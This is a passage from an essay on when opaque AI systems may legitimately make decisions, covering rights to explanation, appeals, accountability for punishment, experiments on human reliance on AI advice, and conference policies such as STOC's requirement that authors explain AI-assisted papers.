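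Kate Vredenburgh, one of several philosophers Buijsman discusses, bases a right to explanation on *informed self-advocacy*. In her view, people need to know how decision-makers reach their decisions so that they can plan their lives around the rules and challenge mistakes and unfairness. Seth Lazar argues that AI systems give some people power over others, and that this power needs proper authority even if its holders use it for the common good.

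But an institution can offer a good appeal without an explainable model. It can have a person who hasn't seen the output decide the case again and give her own reasons. Article 22 of the GDPR similarly lets people obtain human intervention in some automated decisions. Buijsman describes a health insurer that does this before anyone complains. Its system pays claims that score above a threshold and sends the rest to an employee, who assesses them without AI help and approves many. The employee can explain each refusal, and customers whose claims the system paid don't need the model explained to them.

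Appeals alone are a weaker remedy, because they help only the people who bring them. If an agency wrongly refuses 500 people and one in five appeals, 400 will go without their money even if the appeals officer makes no mistakes. If a letter giving the actual reason led half of the 500 to appeal, she could help 250 people instead of 100. People also can't learn from a fresh decision how to succeed next time, unless the agency publishes criteria that its decisions actually follow. Publishing the system's purpose, error rates and known biases helps people oppose the system as a whole, but as Buijsman points out, it doesn't help them challenge the reasoning in their own case.

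### Decisions that need someone to answer for them

Some people would still object to a machine deciding to imprison or kill someone, even if it gave good reasons and allowed appeals. Punishment condemns what a person did, and on this view only someone who can bear responsibility for the judgment is in a position to condemn. Christof Heyns, then the United Nations' expert on unlawful killings, argued similarly in 2013 that machines, which have neither morality nor mortality, should not have the power of life and death over people.

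The New Atlantis' *How to Keep AI From Destroying Prosecution* defends human judgment in criminal cases partly by drawing on a former prosecutor's experience. In one case of alleged assault on an officer, a judge found probable cause, a grand jury indicted the suspect, and the prosecutor added and dropped charges as evidence came in. These steps are easy to draw as a workflow, but the legal reasoning behind each is much harder to capture. A more capable system might overcome that difficulty, but this would not affect the claim that a responsible person must do the condemning.

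A third worry about criminal cases is that a prediction can be accurate and still be a poor reason to act. *When is automated decision making legitimate?* gives the example of a defendant whom a system rates as likely to miss his court date because of how similar people behaved, although he fully intends to appear. If the system is perfectly calibrated and 30% of people with his score would miss their hearings, then 70 of every 100 people detained for having that score would have appeared. Jorgensen (2021), in *Algorithms and the Individual in Criminal Law*, interprets the right to be treated as an individual as a right to a fair share of the burdens and benefits of the rule of law. This interpretation doesn't rule out using statistics, but it requires the court to justify placing the burden of detention on those 70 people.

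Someone can meet the demand for a responsible person by taking responsibility for a system without judging each case. Legislators set the fine for speeding, officials approve the cameras, and nobody considers a driver's circumstances unless the driver objects. A commander can answer for a defence system that shoots down incoming rockets faster than anyone could approve each shot. As with the physicians in Utah's pilots, this works only if the person has real control over the system. The commander must also be able to foresee what it will shoot at.

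The argument that an official exercises judgment by approving a formula in advance is less convincing for a prison sentence. An official who approved a sentencing formula five years ago has judged a type of offence, not this offender. Mandatory minimum sentences do much the same without any AI, and many people object to them for this reason. Whether an offender is owed an individual judgment is a moral question that can't be answered by measuring the formula's performance.

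### Do outcomes themselves favour explanations?

Buijsman argues that even people who care only about results should usually want explanations, because in high-stakes work a person normally makes the decision after seeing the output, and the system's accuracy is a poor guide to the accuracy of that person's decisions. Narayanan (2025), in *What If Algorithmic Fairness Is a Category Error?*, likewise argues that an algorithm's statistical properties have at best an unclear relationship with what happens to people.

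Buijsman cites several experiments:

- People who judged whether hotel reviews were fake, with advice from a system that was right 86% of the time, scored 53.9%. A control group without the advice scored 55.5%. When people disagreed with the system, they kept their own answer 72% of the time.
- Among 181 professional recruiters, those with an 85% accurate system did worse than those with a 75% accurate one. They spent less time on each candidate and made fewer clicks.
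- People who solved puzzles with a chatbot relied on it more if it gave only answers than if it also gave explanations. When its accuracy dropped, the answers-only group went on relying on it just as much.

Explanations should also help an institution to repair a system, because it can fix a fault more easily if it knows the cause.

The first two experiments show that an accurate system can fail to improve decisions, but not that explanations would solve the problem. They could equally support removing the person, since the system that judged hotel reviews would have scored 86% alone. Buijsman sets this option aside because laws such as the AI Act require human oversight, but part of the dispute is whether that oversight improves results. Blackman's review of the debate in medicine, however, finds a compelling case against autonomous black boxes, though not against all medical AI that lacks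 an explanation.

The experiments on reviewers showed that explanations don't reliably help people catch AI errors. Buijsman replies that common kinds of explanation, such as a list of the features that most influenced an output, have also failed to help people predict what a system would do, so studies of them don't test the effect of real understanding. That is plausible, but it also means that nobody has yet shown the benefit of such understanding for the complex systems institutions most want to use.

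How much accuracy to give up for an explanation depends on how many more errors it helps reviewers catch. The following invented comparison assumes that reviewers add no errors of their own.

| | Opaque system | Explainable system |
|---|---|---|
| Error rate before review | 4% | 5% |
| Errors that reviewers catch | 30% | 60% |
| Error rate after review | 2.8% | 2.0% |

The explainable system gives better results even though it is less accurate. The opaque system would do better with the same reviewers if its error rate fell below about 2.9%, and without any reviewers if it fell below 2%. Buijsman accepts that if an opaque system still gives better results after all the problems with oversight and correction are counted, there is no outcome-based argument against it.

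A trial could settle the matter for a particular task by randomly assigning cases to the opaque system alone, the system with a reviewer, the system with a reviewer who also gets explanations, or a person without AI. The researchers would first check that the explanations let reviewers predict the system's outputs on new cases. They would then count the serious errors left after review and appeals, including during a period when they had deliberately made the system less accurate. Buijsman's argument would gain strong support if the group with explanations had the fewest errors. It would fail for that task if reviewers understood the system better but caught no more of its mistakes, or if the opaque system did best alone. The trial would need about 5,300 cases in each group to distinguish a final error rate of 3% from one of 4%.

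Buijsman recommends using AI in ways that let the final decision be explained without it. In one sepsis project, the system suggests possible diagnoses and the tests that would best distinguish them, and doctors decide from the test results. In a Swedish breast-screening study, a radiologist and an AI system read each mammogram independently, so the AI could not sway the radiologist. This advice is sensible where the work can be divided this way, but it is less useful to a court or benefits office that wants the system precisely because people can't decide every case.

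### A conference that wants more than a correct proof

In mathematics, we can know that a proof is correct even if nobody understands it, because a computer can check a formal proof. The Symposium on Theory of Computing (STOC), a leading conference in theoretical computer science, has had to decide whether a correct proof is enough. STOC's *Explaining the New Policies*, for its 2027 meeting, says that AI has made it much easier to write papers that solve important open problems without understanding the problems or why anyone cares about them, and that anyone who writes such a paper probably couldn't answer questions about it.

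STOC lets authors use AI if they disclose any substantial use. All authors must be human and take full responsibility, and each may submit at most five papers. They must also record a video of 20 to 30 minutes explaining the work. STOC's *Author Video Instructions* allow AI to help with the slides and editing, but a human author has to appear and give the talk. Reviewers don't have to watch the video. If they do and the talk is poor, they may reject the paper without considering its technical merits.

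Some of STOC's reasons are practical. The two previous meetings drew about 800 submissions each, and the public list for 2027 has 1,665. If the committee's 99 members divided the videos so that one person watched each, every member would have about seven hours of video to watch. But the committee also wants the conference to be a place where researchers learn from one another, and a speaker who can't answer basic questions defeats that purpose even if the theorem is true.

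The rule could exclude a correct and important result, which sounds like the harm London warns about. But the harm is much smaller here because submissions are public, so other researchers can read and use a rejected proof. A patient whose hospital rejects an accurate diagnosis can't benefit from it in the same way. An institution can more easily justify insisting on understanding when an output keeps its value after being rejected.

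Someone other than the author can also come to understand a proof after it is released. After OpenAI released an AI-written proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, a central problem about how closely computers can approximate the best answers to hard problems, the computer scientist Dana Moshkovitz studied the proof with colleagues and with GPT-6 Astra. Aaronson says in *Podcast about the Topic* that she has given whiteboard talks on it and probably now understands it as well as anyone. STOC's rule requires this understanding from the authors, though others might be better able to provide it.

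FAccT, a conference on fairness and accountability in computing, has also moved from restricting AI use to holding authors responsible for it. According to *Preparing for FAccT 2027* (Jacobs, Gama and colleagues, 2026), the conference banned AI-generated text from its 2026 papers but will accept it in 2027 if authors disclose it and take full responsibility. STOC calls its own rules experiments, which will have worked if the talks are better and few good papers are lost.

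### Which objections would survive a perfect system?

One way to sort these objections is to imagine a system that never makes a mistake and ask which of them would remain.

| Objection | What could answer it | What would remain |
|---|---|---|
| Opaque systems weaken human oversight | Fewer serious errors after review and appeals | Nothing |
| People can't get mistakes corrected | Fewer mistakes, and prompt fresh decisions by a person | Nothing |
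| People can't plan around the decisions | Published criteria that the decisions follow | The objection to any criteria that nobody can state |
| A public body can't defend its reasons | An official who understands the case and can justify the result | The objection to any result that no official can justify |
| A responsible person must condemn or kill | For some people, an accountable person who authorises the system | For others, the whole objection |

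*When is automated decision making legitimate?* describes a student who is proud of her creative essay and gets full marks, but is disappointed to learn that a computer graded it. She wanted a person to read it. She has no mistake to appeal and doesn't need an explanation of the grade.

For some decisions the idea of a perfect system makes no sense, because there is no set of correct answers to check its outputs against. A system can be right or wrong about whether a defendant will miss a hearing, but not in the same way about how many years a robbery deserves. If it matches the sentences that judges usually give, its accuracy is only agreement with judges, and a higher score does not address the objection that those sentences are too harsh.

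People who object to relying on an AI system however well it performs should still say how many more errors they would accept to avoid using it. If judges wrongly imprison 20 people in every 1,000 cases and a system would wrongly imprison 10, keeping the judges means that 10 more innocent people go to prison. Someone may reasonably think that being judged by a human is worth that much to the other 990, but the 10 would be entitled to an explanation.
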